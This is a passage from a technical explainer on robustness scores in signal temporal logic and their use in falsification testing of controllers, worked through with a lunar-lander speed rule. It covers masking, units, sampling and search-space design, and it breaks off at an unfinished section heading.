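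Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the score equals the tolerated disturbance when a trajectory satisfies a formula that uses only "and" and "always" above its predicates, or violates one that uses only "or" and "eventually" there. The car's speed limit is a formula of the first kind. The lander's rule contains an "or" inside an "always", so its score is guaranteed only to be a lower limit on the tolerated disturbance. For descent A the two happen to be equal, because a speed just above 0.5 at the third moment would break the rule.

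The guarantee covers only the recorded moments. Between its second and third moments, descent A falls 0.7 metres and slows by 0.6 metres per second. If both changes are steady, the lander passes 0.96 metres at 0.54 metres per second, which breaks the rule with a score of about −0.04. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a score from samples also shows whether the continuous motion breaks the rule. One is that the signal must not move further between samples than the score allows, and descent A fails this badly. A simulator that records many moments per second leaves much smaller gaps.

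The guarantee also covers only changes in the trajectory, not changes in the environment parameters w. Descent A's score of 0.1 does not mean that the lander can tolerate an altimeter error of 0.1 metres, since such an error could delay the braking and change the later speeds by much more. To draw a conclusion about w, the tester would have to know how far a change in w can move the trajectory. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, study this for changes in the initial state of systems with neural controllers. They call the resulting change in the trajectory its sensitivity and train separate neural networks to approximate it from simulated runs. They also note that trajectories from neighbouring states can diverge. The guarantee covers changes in values but not in timing, so a run with a high score might still miss a deadline if an event came slightly later.

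### Minimising one score is maximising the other

The rules apply equally to the violation predicate, eventually(h < 1 ∧ v > 0.5). "And" takes the smaller of 1 − h and v − 0.5, and "eventually" takes the maximum over the run:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi,\xi)=\max_{t\in[0,T]}\ \min\big(1-h(t),\ v(t)-0.5\big).$$

For descent A, the smaller values at the four moments are −2, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.2. The largest is −0.1, so ¬φ is false. For descent B, they are −2, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the largest is 0.2, so ¬φ is true. Each result is the earlier score with its sign reversed. This is true of every trajectory, because a minus sign turns a minimum into a maximum and a maximum into a minimum:

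$$-\min_t \max(a_t,b_t)=\max_t \min(-a_t,-b_t).$$

Fainekos and Pappas show that De Morgan's laws hold for scores as well as for true and false. A tester can therefore put one minus sign in front of ρ(φ) or work the negation inwards line by line, and the number will be the same. Over the whole set W of allowed conditions,

$$\min_{w\in W}\rho(\varphi,\xi(w))=-\max_{w\in W}\rho(\neg\varphi,\xi(w)),$$

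and the same w achieves both. Searching for the lowest score of the rule and searching for the highest score of its violation are the same search.

This makes a hand-written negation easy to check, because its score and the rule's score must add up to zero on any trajectory. The faulty version that keeps "always" and reverses only the speed limit, always(h < 1 → v > 0.5), scores −0.1 on descent B, and the rule scores −0.2. The sum is −0.3, so one of the two formulas is wrong.

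### The full objective

The optimiser controls w, not the trajectory, so the complete problem is

$$\min_{w\in W}\rho(\varphi,\xi(w))=\min_{w\in W}\ \min_{t\in[0,T]}\ \max\big(h_w(t)-1,\ 0.5-v_w(t)\big),$$

where h_w and v_w are the height and speed in the run that w produces. The two minima correspond to "there is a w" and "there is a time t" in the falsifier's task. They differ greatly in cost. Once a run is on record, a program can find the minimum over time by going through the recorded moments once. The minimum over w requires a new simulation for every value the optimiser tries.

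In the car benchmark of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the near miss and the violation described earlier differ only in the throttle. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives the near miss, while full throttle at all seven gives the violation. The speed also passes 120 in the near miss, but only after the 20 seconds the rule covers, so it doesn't affect the score. An optimiser receives only w and the final number, unless the tester gives it more.

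The search can stop at the first score below zero, even if that score is far from the true minimum, but a tester may want to continue. Ghosh and colleagues rank failures by score, treating those with lower scores as more dangerous, though this ranking is only as sensible as the margins in the formula.

### When positive means unsafe

In some work, positive values mean unsafe rather than safe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, estimate how close a humanoid robot is to falling or hitting an obstacle. Their safety signal is positive when the robot violates a constraint and zero or negative when it is safe. The value of a state is the highest level the signal reaches from that state onward. Work on safe reinforcement learning often uses a similar convention, in which a positive cost marks an unsafe state.

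For the lander, a signal in this style would be the smaller of 1 − h and v − 0.5, and its maximum over the run equals ρ(¬φ). Descent A gets −0.1 and descent B gets 0.2. Changing the sign also swaps minimum and maximum inside the formula. Chen and colleagues combine signals for balance, distance and contact by taking the largest, because one violated constraint is enough to make the robot unsafe. In STL, the same requirement is an "and" of three safety conditions, so its score is the smallest of three margins. Copying "max" from such a paper into an STL score without changing the sign would turn the "and" into an "or".

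A falsifier that minimises a signal of this kind selects A over B and moves towards the safest run it can find. If it also treats any value below zero as a violation, it will report an ordinary safe landing as a counterexample, probably on the first simulation, and the tester will notice. The error is harder to spot if a separate, correct check decides what counts as a violation. The search then uses its simulation budget on ever gentler descents and finds no violations, which looks like evidence of a good controller. The tester can prevent this by scoring one known safe run and one known violation before the search begins. For the lander, B must score lower than A.

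### Rules about a single decision

Some safety rules concern one output of the network rather than a whole run. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, define such a rule by a region I of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs. With N for the network, the rule and its negation are

$$\forall x\in I:\ N(x)\notin U \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x\in I:\ N(x)\in U .$$

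Neither formula involves time or uses "always" or "eventually", and the tester varies the network's input x directly instead of the environment parameters w. The tester evaluates each candidate x by running the network once, without a simulator.

One of their test cases is a set of networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. Each network takes the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It produces five outputs, one for "clear of conflict" and four for turns of different directions and strengths, and the system chooses the action with the largest output. One rule covers a distant, slow intruder: at least 50,000 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 900 or more. In that region, the output for "clear of conflict", y₁, must not be the smallest of the five. The violation is that y₁ is at or below all the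 others. The score of the rule follows from the usual rules for "not" and "and":

$$\max(y_1-y_2,\ y_1-y_3,\ y_1-y_4,\ y_1-y_5)=y_1-\min(y_2,y_3,y_4,y_5).$$

This margin is in the units of the network's outputs, not in feet or seconds. An optimiser can minimise it over the five inputs. Yang and colleagues go further and calculate the exact set of inputs in the region that lead to unsafe outputs, which is possible because their networks are built from simple units that make the output piecewise linear. In the worst case, the number of pieces can double with each unit, and each of these networks has 300 units.

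*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) uses rules of this type to forbid a particular action, such as driving forwards when an obstacle is ahead. In its example, the outputs for three actions are 3, 1 and 2, the robot takes the action with the largest output, and the first action is forbidden. Subtracting the forbidden action's output from all three gives 0, −2 and −1, which counts as a violation because none of the differences is positive. The 0 is the forbidden output minus itself. It doesn't affect the yes-or-no test, but including it in a score would prevent the largest difference from ever falling below zero. Without it, the score is the larger of −2 and −1, which is −1.

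The choice between minimum and maximum matters here too. The condition Marchesini and colleagues write down requires the forbidden action's output to be smaller than every other output, which corresponds to a minimum over the differences. Their algorithm tests only whether the forbidden action has the largest output, which corresponds to a maximum. If the forbidden action's output were 2 and the others were 1 and 3, the robot would take the action with output 3 and the algorithm would correctly find no violation, but the written condition would fail because 2 is larger than 1.

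For the lander, such a rule might require at least 80 per cent thrust whenever the observed height is below 1 and the observed speed is above 0.5. Its score is the thrust minus 0.8, and a search could test thousands of observations in the time a detailed simulator needs for one descent. But a controller could obey this rule everywhere and still break φ, because a lander in that region is already too fast and full thrust cannot undo that. The search could also find a violation at an observation that no descent produces.

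## Why can the score mislead the search?

The sign of the robustness score is reliable, but an optimiser works from its size. It compares the runs it has already tried and looks for new environment parameters near those with the lowest scores. This works only if a lower score means that a run came closer to a violation or, among violations, that it was worse. The lander's score,

$$\rho(\varphi,\xi)=\min_{t}\ \max\big(h(t)-1,\ 0.5-v(t)\big),$$

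often has neither meaning.

### Runs that never test the rule

A lander that hovers at 1.2 metres for the whole run scores 0.5, because its speed is zero and 0.5 − v is the larger margin. Descent A, the correct landing, scores only 0.1. The hover satisfies the rule vacuously, since the speed limit doesn't apply at that height, but the score can't be used to detect this because a hover at 0.8 metres, where the limit does apply, also scores 0.5.

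Suppose the simulation reaches its time limit when a lander is at a height of 1.2 metres, descending at 1 metre per second. Its score is 0.2. An optimiser would rate descent A as more promising, although A landed gently and this lander would have broken the rule a fifth of a second later unless it braked hard.

Vacuous satisfaction, earlier called "antecedent failure", has long been known in hardware verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never produces a request. It also quotes IBM researchers, who reported in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.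 The figure is for hardware, so it is little guide to how often the problem occurs with learned controllers.

To check whether a run is vacuous, a tester can replace part of the formula with "false". If that part made no difference to the verdict, the verdict will not change. For the lander, replacing "v ≤ 0.5" with "false" turns the rule into "h is never below 1". A run that satisfies this stricter rule never tested the speed limit, so the tester only has to record the lowest height in each run to find the vacuous ones. A few vacuous runs are not a problem, but if none of a thousand runs went below one metre, the absence of violations is no evidence that the controller respects the limit.

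### Height can hide speed

When the lander is above one metre and descending faster than 0.5 metres per second, its height margin is positive and its speed margin is negative. The score at each moment is the larger of the two margins, so here it equals the height margin regardless of speed. At two metres, the lander scores 1 whether it is falling at 0.6 metres per second or at 6. The search therefore favours gusts that bring the lander lower over gusts that make it fall faster, even though a fast fall at two metres makes a violation below one metre much more likely.

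This effect is called masking, or "shadowing" in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025). It also happens over time, because "always" takes the minimum across the recorded moments. In descent A, the lander passes 1.5 metres at 1 metre per second. If a gust raised that speed to 3 metres per second and the controller recovered before the next recorded moment, the score would still be 0.1.

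In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the same effect with a margin that stays near 3 for a minute, apart from one dip to 1. A second dip to 1 does not change the standard score, although the system has now come close to failing twice. They call a score sensitive if it changes whenever the margin of any elementary condition changes. The standard score is not sensitive, because it depends on only one margin at any time.

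### Metres or centimetres

Taking the larger of h − 1 and 0.5 − v means comparing metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the units chosen. Descent B scores −0.2, the larger of its height margin of −0.2 and its speed margin of −0.4. If height is measured in centimetres, the height margin becomes −20, the speed margin stays at −0.4, and the same flight scores −0.4.

A change of units cannot turn a violation into a pass, because it doesn't change the sign of either margin. It can change which of two violations looks worse. Suppose a third descent, C, obeys the rule until a late gust pushes it to 0.8 metres per second at a height of 0.3 metres:

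| Descent | Critical moment | Score, height in metres | Score, height in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 m at 0.9 m/s | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.3 m at 0.8 m/s | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In metres C is the worse failure, and in centimetres B is.

Units can also cause masking. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider a robot whose position, on a scale from 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery, on a scale from 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the score is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100. In a search for a low-battery failure, the score would show no progress until the level was almost down to 30. Published test rules also mix units. For example, Ghosh and colleagues test a car that must climb out of a valley, and their score combines the time taken to reach the goal,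 the distance from the starting point and the deviation from a speed bound.

### Crashes that all score the same

The lander's height h cannot be negative, so h − 1 is never below −1. The score is the maximum of h − 1 and 0.5 − v, so it can't fall below −1 either. At touchdown, it saturates at −1 once the speed v reaches 1.5 metres per second, so touchdowns at 15 or 150 metres per second get the same score.

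Any rule of the form "A implies B" has this limit. At each moment its score is

$$\rho(A\rightarrow B)=\max\big(-\rho(A),\ \rho(B)\big)\ \ge\ -\rho(A),$$

so a violation can never score lower than minus the margin by which the condition A holds.

The low-battery rule for a quadcopter from Ghosh and colleagues has the score max(b − 0.3, 3 − h), where b is the fraction of battery left and h is the height in metres. Because b cannot fall below 0, the score cannot fall below −0.3, however high the quadcopter flies. A quadcopter at 100 metres with 29 per cent of its battery left scores −0.01, while one at 3.05 metres with 25 per cent left scores −0.05. Ranking failures by score, as Ghosh and colleagues do, would therefore treat the quadcopter that is 5 centimetres too high as more dangerous than the one that is 97 metres too high. Measuring the battery in percentage points would reverse the order,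 because the high flight would score −1 and the low one would still score −0.05.

The quadcopter rule is only an illustration in the paper, and the ranking does make sense for some of the rules tested there. In the test of a car that must stop before an obstacle, the score is the smallest distance left in front of the obstacle, so a lower score means that the car went further past it.

Saturation matters when the tester wants to find the worst failure or decide which failures to fix first, but not when the search stops at its first violation. Once the lander hits the ground at 1.5 metres per second, the score doesn't guide the search towards conditions that make it hit harder.

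### Rescaling the margins

The obvious fix for the units problem is to divide each margin by a typical size for that quantity. Mehdipour and colleagues scale every signal to lie between −1 and 1 and call this step essential in practice. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so the verdict stays the same.

Choosing the typical size is difficult because equally reasonable choices can rank B and C differently. Suppose the lander's height can reach 10 metres and its speed 3 metres per second. Dividing each margin by the full range of its signal gives B a score of −0.02 and C a score of −0.07, so C is worse. It is just as reasonable to divide each margin by the furthest it can go past its limit, which is 1 metre for height and 2.5 metres per second for speed. B then scores −0.16 and C −0.12, so B is worse. Normalising stops the ranking from depending on the units, but the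 tester still has to choose a scale and justify it.

After scaling, a score of 0.1 also no longer guarantees that the result holds under disturbances of up to 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second, so the tester has to convert the score back into each unit. Scaling does not remove masking, vacuous satisfaction or saturation. With full-range scaling, for example, every hard crash still gets the same score, −0.1 instead of −1.

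### Measuring only the speed

Another repair uses height only to decide when the speed limit applies:

$$\rho_{\text{zone}}(\xi)=\min_{t:\,h(t)<1}\big(0.5-v(t)\big).$$

Descent A still scores 0.1, and B now scores −0.4 whatever unit is used for height. A touchdown at 10 metres per second scores −9.5, so faster crashes get lower scores. The sign is still correct, because the score is negative exactly when the lander exceeds 0.5 metres per second at some point below one metre.

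If the lander never goes below one metre, however, there are no moments to take the minimum over, so the score is undefined. That makes vacuous runs easy to spot, but the optimiser needs a number. If the program returns the same large number for all of them, the scores don't show which runs came closest to entering the zone. A tester could instead return 100 plus the lowest height, so that the search first brings the lander down and then looks for high speeds. The score then drops abruptly at one metre, from 101.01 for a hover at 1.01 metres to 0.5 for a hover at 0.99. Optimisers that assume a smooth score may handle this jump badly.

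The new score also lacks the standard score's guarantee about nearby trajectories. For example, B scores −0.4, but raising it by only 0.2 metres at its critical moment would take it out of the zone and remove the violation.

*QB-Robustness* applies a similar idea to formulas in general. It is the score used by ForeSee, a falsification tool entered in the yearly competition that Khandait and colleagues report on. The score measures one part of a formula as a number (quantitative, the "Q") and treats the other parts as true or false (Boolean, the "B"). It never compares the numerical values of two subformulas, so the scale problem does not arise.

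For the lander, this idea allows two scores. One measures speed while the lander is below one metre, as above, and the other measures h − 1 while the lander is descending faster than 0.5. On the second score, B gets −0.2 and A gets 0.5, since the lowest height at which A was recorded going too fast was 1.5 metres. Both scores have the right sign whenever they are defined. However, someone has to choose which part to measure, and a poor choice can waste simulations. ForeSee makes this choice part of the search.

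### Adding the margins

Other repairs keep every part of the formula in the score but replace the minimum and maximum. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues use an additive semantics, which stores the verdict and its strength separately, as "true" or "false" and a number that is never negative. The arithmetic therefore can't change the verdict. If both parts of an "and" are true, with strengths x and y, the combined strength is

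$$\frac{1}{1/x+1/y},$$

which is also the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. It changes whenever x or y changes, but the smaller one counts for much more: strengths of 0.1 and 10 combine to about 0.099. If both parts are false, their strengths add. The rules for "or" are the reverse, and "always" combines all the moments in its window as one long "and", with an adjustment for the length of the time step.

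With this additive score, the second dip in the earlier example does lower the result. But Lidén Eddeland and colleagues also describe a signal whose margin dips almost to zero after staying above the original signal's margin for a long stretch. The score therefore rates this signal as safer than the original, although it comes much closer to failing.

The additive semantics doesn't fix the lander's masking. When exactly one part of an "or" is true, the strength of the "or" is the strength of that part alone. When the lander is above one metre and faster than 0.5, only the height part is true, so speed still has no effect. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues acknowledge this gap. For implications, they also multiply the strength of the condition by a constant, which steers the optimiser towards making the condition true before it works on the rest. In this example, the optimiser would first try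 to get the lander below one metre.

Adding up violations over time creates a new problem, because a faster crash can receive a milder score. Suppose a lander covers its last metre at a steady speed, the recording ends at touchdown, and the constant is 1. With false results written as negative numbers, the additive score is about −0.20 at 1.5 metres per second and about −0.04 at 10.5. At any given height the faster lander's violation is larger, but it lasts only a seventh as long, so the total is smaller. A search for the worst crash using this score would therefore favour the slower one.

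The result also depends on how the tester writes the formula. Repeating a true condition, as in "p and p", halves its strength but does not change the standard score.

### Averaging and smoothing

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with averages. For an "and" whose parts are all true, with scores η₁ to ηₘ, the result is a geometric mean:

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1+\eta_i)\Big)^{1/m}-1 .$$

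If two parts of the formula score 0.2 each, the combined score is 0.2. If they score 0.2 and 1, it is 0.55. The standard score is 0.2 in both cases. If any part is false, the combined score is the ordinary average with every true part counted as zero. A positive combined score provably means the formula holds, and a negative one means it fails.

For a falsifier, the drawback is that averaging dilutes violations. A violation at one moment out of a thousand is averaged with 999 zeros, so even a severe one scores barely below zero. When an "or" is true, its false parts also count as zero, which again hides the lander's excess speed while it is above one metre. Mehdipour and colleagues designed the method to find good control actions, and they did not test it as a way of finding failures in their case studies.

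Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, propose a "semi-linear" score for a different reason. They want a tester and a manufacturer to compute a score together without the tester revealing the formula or the manufacturer revealing the recorded trajectory. Under the cryptography, additions take much less work than minima and maxima, so they average the parts of an "or" and keep the minimum for "and". Their score is positive exactly when the standard score is positive. All other runs score zero, so the score cannot rank violations. That is acceptable because they aim to stop at the first bug.

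Smoothing has yet another aim, which is to remove the kinks that minima and maxima put into the score, so that an optimiser can follow its slope. A common choice replaces the minimum of ρ₁ to ρₙ with

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\beta\rho_i},$$

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. This can get the sign wrong. If the lander's margin is 0.1 at each of 100 recorded moments and β is 10, the smoothed minimum is 0.1 − ln(100)/10, or about −0.36. A safe landing now looks like a violation. Smoothing a maximum causes the opposite error and can make a narrow violation look safe. The tester can still use the smoothed number to guide the search, as long as the standard score decides what counts as a counterexample.

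Singh and Saha describe a softmax version, due to Várnai and Dimarogonas, that does keep the sign. It takes a weighted average in which the lowest scores have the most weight, but raising one part's score can lower the total. With its constant set to 1, scores of 0.1 and 0.3 combine to 0.124, while 0.1 and 0.5 combine to 0.107. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues call this kind of behaviour disastrous for falsification, because a test that comes strictly closer to failure can get a worse score from the optimiser's point of view. Singh and Saha propose a smoothed score that deliberately gives up the sign guarantee. They use it as a reward for training controllers, where they argue that the guarantee is unnecessary. A falsifier that used it would need a separate check for violations.

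### Experimental comparisons

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared the standard and additive scores on four simulated systems. They added a constant score, which is 100 for every pass and −100 for every violation and so gives the optimiser no guidance. It serves as a stand-in for random testing. All three used the same optimiser, simulated annealing, with at most 1,000 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 20 for a selection of their tests:

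| Rule under test | Standard | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: engine reaches 2,000 rpm within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Car: in fourth gear with throttle between 45 and 50, engine stays below 3,500 rpm | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Car: a newly engaged gear stays engaged for 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Fuel control: air-fuel ratio stays within 17% of its target | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Signal converter: three states stay between −1 and 1, input up to ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
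| Signal converter: same rule, input up to ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Artificial system built to mislead the search | 3 | 3 | 20 |

Like the lander's rule, the fourth-gear rule sets a limit that applies only under a condition, and the additive score has its clearest advantage on this rule. A likely reason is that the margins have different units. The engine-speed margin can run to thousands of revolutions per minute, while the throttle margins never exceed 50, so the standard maximum mostly reflects engine speed. The additive score also changes with the throttle while the condition is false and the engine is below its limit. When Lidén Eddeland and colleagues lowered the limit to 3,000, all three scores succeeded in every attempt.

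The two converter rows make it even harder to recommend one score in general. Only the range of the input differs between them, yet the better score changes from additive to standard. When Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested the three states separately, they could push only one of them out of bounds. They suggest that including the other two in the score dilutes the useful information.

The artificial system shows that a score can be worse than no score. It breaks the rule when its output turns negative, which happens only when both inputs exceed 0.9. Everywhere else, the output gets smaller as the inputs get smaller, so a search that follows the score moves away from the failures. The constant score doesn't steer the search away from them, and it succeeded every time. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the best choice of score depends on both the rule and the system, and that choosing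 is very difficult when the system is a black box. With only 20 attempts per setting, small differences such as 12 against 13 are not meaningful.

Koll and colleagues ran a larger comparison of their semi-linear score with the standard one. They used models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16, with three formulas for each and 100 trials for every combination of model, formula and score. They found no statistically significant difference in how often the searches found a violation, and the smallest p-value was 0.066. This is limited evidence that the scores perform equally, because a comparison with 100 trials on each side could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. They had also chosen formulas that searches using the standard score falsified in 55 to 90 per cent of attempts, which excludes rules like the fourth-gear one, where those searches never succeeded.

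### Hand-written hints

An engineer who knows how a system is likely to fail can put that knowledge into the score. ATheNA, another tool in the competition, minimises a weighted average of the usual robustness score and a manual fitness function, which an engineer writes for each rule. Khandait and colleagues list the functions and weights for 29 requirements. For the rule that a car must stay below a speed of 120, the manual function has a weight of 60 per cent and favours a high throttle for the first 17 seconds and little braking for the first 25. For the F-16, the manual function favours a large initial roll and a steep nose-down attitude.

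The manual function has at least half the weight in 22 of the 29 requirements, and all of it in two rules about gears. This makes sense, because a rule about whether the car is in first gear gives a search very little to measure. For one rule about a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, the robustness score has a weight of only 0.2.

The sign of the combined score no longer shows whether a run obeyed the rule. If the robustness score is 0.1, the manual term is −1 and the weights are equal, the average is −0.45 even though the run obeyed the rule. The tester therefore has to check every candidate against the formula.

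The larger drawback is that the method requires an engineer's time and knowledge. ATheNA used functions written by reverse-engineering each model, so it gives up much of the advantage of black-box testing. A trained network may offer little to reverse-engineer, although the engineer can still reason about the vehicle and its sensors. For the lander, the engineer could sensibly favour altimeters that read too high, since that error delays the final braking. The search would probably find the late-braking failure quickly, but it would run fewer simulations with altimeters that read correctly and could miss a failure that needs only an unlucky gust.

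## What makes continuous control tasks harder to score and search?

The physics and the simulator cause some difficulties even when the formula is well chosen and the units are sensible. Most searches rely on similar environment parameters giving similar scores, but this pattern breaks as soon as the lander touches the ground.

### Contact with the ground

Suppose a lander lands on one leg. Its feet are 2 metres out from its centre line and its centre of mass is 2 metres above them, so it balances at a tilt of 45 degrees. It rocks back onto both legs from 44 degrees but topples onto its side from 46. If the rule limits the final tilt to 10 degrees, the score is 10 minus the final tilt, which gives +10 for the first landing and about −80 for the second. A slightly stronger gust could therefore change the score by about 90.

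The score also stays the same as the touchdown tilt approaches this drop. Every touchdown between 0 and 44 degrees ends upright and scores exactly +10, so the scores don't show that 44 degrees is closer to a failure than 5. The tester can guide the search with the tilt at touchdown instead, as long as the final tilt still decides what counts as a violation. If the lander arrives with some speed, it may also bounce off the first leg to touch the ground, and small differences in angle then change how it comes down again.

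Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, searched for failures of a controller they had trained on a simulated lunar lander. Their search predicts the score at untried settings from the scores at nearby ones, assuming that the score varies smoothly, but they acknowledge that robustness values "are not continuous functions". Even when the tilt changes smoothly within each run, the final tilt can jump between two runs with almost the same settings, so smooth margins don't solve this. Some optimisers are designed to cope with such jumps.

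Contact sensors cause a related problem. Two of the lunar lander's eight state variables are flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. A flag is either true or false, so it has no margin. Suppose the rule is "if a leg is touching, v must be at most 0.5", and the tester codes the flag c as +1 for contact and −1 for no contact. The score at each moment is then

$$\max(-c,\ 0.5-v).$$

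This score equals 1 for any descending lander still in the air, so a lander 8 metres up gets the same score as one a centimetre from hitting the ground at 5 metres per second. Replacing −c with the height of the lowest foot gives the search a margin that shrinks as the lander comes down. Shahrooei and colleagues leave the flags out of the trajectory they score.

Evidence from training suggests that an agent can learn much less from a yes-or-no signal than from a graded one. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, turned temporal-logic formulas into rewards and compared true-or-false versions with graded ones. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing its tip up to a target height, average task completion during training was 4.8 per cent with the true-or-false reward and 94.8 per cent with the graded one. The graded version also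 rewarded upward speed, so grading alone may not explain the whole difference. In the lunar lander task, the figures were 43.4 and 45.6 per cent. Adalat and Belardinelli attribute such differences between tasks to how well a graded measure can be defined from what the agent observes.

### What happens between samples

As descent A showed, a lander can break the rule between two recorded moments without affecting the score. At 10 samples a second, a lander falling at 12 metres per second moves 1.2 metres between samples. It can be at 1.1 metres in one sample and hit the ground before the next. If the simulator doesn't record the impact, the recording contains no moment below one metre, so the lander's score is +0.1 and the crash counts as a pass.

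This would happen in about one in six such crashes, because the speed limit applies over only 1 metre of each 1.2-metre step. In the rest, the score depends on where the last sample falls. For two identical crashes, a last sample at 0.9 metres gives a score of −0.1 and one at 0.1 metres gives −0.9. Starting the lander slightly higher shifts all the samples, so the score rises and falls with the starting height for reasons unrelated to the controller.

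The simulator must record more than 12 times a second to guarantee at least one sample below a metre at that speed. Recording the exact moment of touchdown also solves the problem in this case. The falsification competition that Khandait and colleagues report on uses a 0.01-second step for all its main benchmarks, which would put the lander's samples 12 centimetres apart.

Sparse sampling can also make a program report violations that never happened. Skipping moments can only lower the maximum used to score "eventually" or leave it unchanged, so a rule that the system obeyed may appear broken. For "always", the score is a minimum, which can only rise or stay the same when moments are skipped, and this may hide a violation.

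In the competition, for example, the organisers check each team's submitted inputs with an independent program, and they could not confirm some of the violations that FalCAuN reported. This tool observes the system at fixed intervals and builds a simplified finite-state model, which it can check exhaustively. Khandait and colleagues explain that the tool evaluates the formulas in discrete time, so it misses behaviour between the observed points. They had expected this to some degree.

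One of the unconfirmed results concerned a line of five cars, where y₄ and y₅ are the positions of the last two:

$$\text{always}_{[0,65]}\ \text{eventually}_{[0,30]}\ \text{always}_{[0,5]}\ \big(y_5-y_4\ge 8\big).$$

The requirement is that at any time in the first 65 seconds, a five-second period with a gap of at least 8 must begin within the next 30 seconds. For this model, FalCAuN used points 5 seconds apart. Suppose the gap is at least 8 only from second 1 to second 9. Seconds 1 to 6 would qualify as such a period, but at seconds 0, 5 and 10, the gap is large enough only at 5. A program that considers only five-second periods starting at those points would find none that qualifies and would report a violation.

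The current version of FalCAuN can account for the highest and lowest values between sample points, but this prevents the error only when the formula has no nested temporal operators. The car rule has three nested ones. Closer sample points would help, but they make the checking problem larger, and the FalCAuN experiments used the shortest interval that the model checker could handle. Such a falsifier can still be useful if the tester re-simulates each reported counterexample with a fine time step and scores the result.

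### Episodes that end too soon

Simulators often end an episode when the lander crashes. If the recording program saves the state before each action and stops when the episode ends, it never saves the crash. Reinforcement learning software may also reset the simulator immediately, so the next recorded state is the start of a new descent. The tester has to save the final state separately, before the reset.

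Even a recording that runs right up to the crash may be too short to show a violation. Shahrooei and colleagues require the lander to stay within a range of horizontal positions, tilt by no more than 45 degrees and spin no faster than 0.2 radians per second. A lander that falls straight down without tilting satisfies all three conditions until it hits the ground, at any speed. The impact might send it tumbling, which would break the limits on tilt and spin, but a simulator that stops at impact never computes the tumble. The tester can either let the simulation run for a few seconds after impact or add a speed limit to the rule.

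Adalat and Belardinelli train agents with a fixed penalty, which an agent receives for the rest of the episode once it breaks a safety rule. Their definition also covers failures that end the episode immediately. A falsifier could likewise give every forbidden crash a fixed negative score, so that a crash is never scored as a pass because its final state is missing, but all crashes would then look equally bad.

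Time limits cause similar errors. Shahrooei and colleagues use three versions of the lunar lander that differ in accuracy and computing time. Episodes last at most 200 steps in the least accurate version, 400 in the middle one and 800 in the most accurate, so a violation at step 600 can appear only in the most accurate version. For an "always" rule without a deadline, extending a run can lower its score but never raise it, which makes scores from runs of different lengths hard to compare. The least accurate version also has no wind and rounds its sensor readings to two decimal places, so it can produce violations that don't occur in the most accurate one. They therefore check counterexamples from the less accurate versions before counting them as real.

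### How many numbers to search over

The size of the search depends on what the tester varies. Shahrooei and colleagues vary four numbers for the lunar lander, which change its initial horizontal and vertical position and velocity. Their tests of a cart balancing a pole use six, because they also vary the pole's mass and length. The competition's F-16 benchmark uses three.

Initial conditions alone can't describe a gust that arrives just before touchdown. If the tester sets a horizontal and a vertical gust at each of 800 steps, w contains 1,600 numbers. Corso and colleagues call the search space combinatorially large because a failure consists of a whole sequence of disturbances. Even with one gust per step and only three possible strengths, there would be 3⁸⁰⁰ sequences, or more than 10³⁸¹.

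Testers usually set values only at a few control points, as with the throttle and brake in the earlier car benchmark. If the gust stays constant between these points, ten points and three strengths give only 59,049 sequences. In one version of the competition, the tools set the throttle and brake of the leading car in the five-car model once every 5 seconds for 100 seconds. This takes 40 numbers, compared with 20,000 for setting both at every 0.01-second step.

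The reduction also excludes some disturbances. With control points 5 seconds apart, the search cannot produce a one-second gust, so a controller that fails only in short gusts will appear safe. It also cannot produce rapid alternation between updraught and downdraught, which might make the controller overcorrect. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) compares ways of generating inputs by how well they cover the possible values, times and frequencies.

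The shape of the inputs can greatly affect the results even when the system and the rule stay the same. The competition has one version in which teams choose the shape of the inputs, subject to some limits, and another that requires piecewise-constant inputs. One rule says that a car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random testing broke this rule in one of ten attempts in the first version, but in all ten in the second, after about 20 simulations on average. One optimiser in the tool Ψ-TaLiRo, whose team used smooth curves in the first version and steps in the second, went from no successes to ten. Sudden changes in throttle probably make the gearbox shift more often. But the corresponding rule for second gear was easier to break in the first version, where random testing needed about 4 simulations on average, compared with 74 in the second.

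A tester who already knows where a failure lies could place a control point there, which would make the search look better than it is. The competition's teams therefore agreed that testers should base the input shape on the problem's specification, not on knowledge of the solution.

### How strong a disturbance may be

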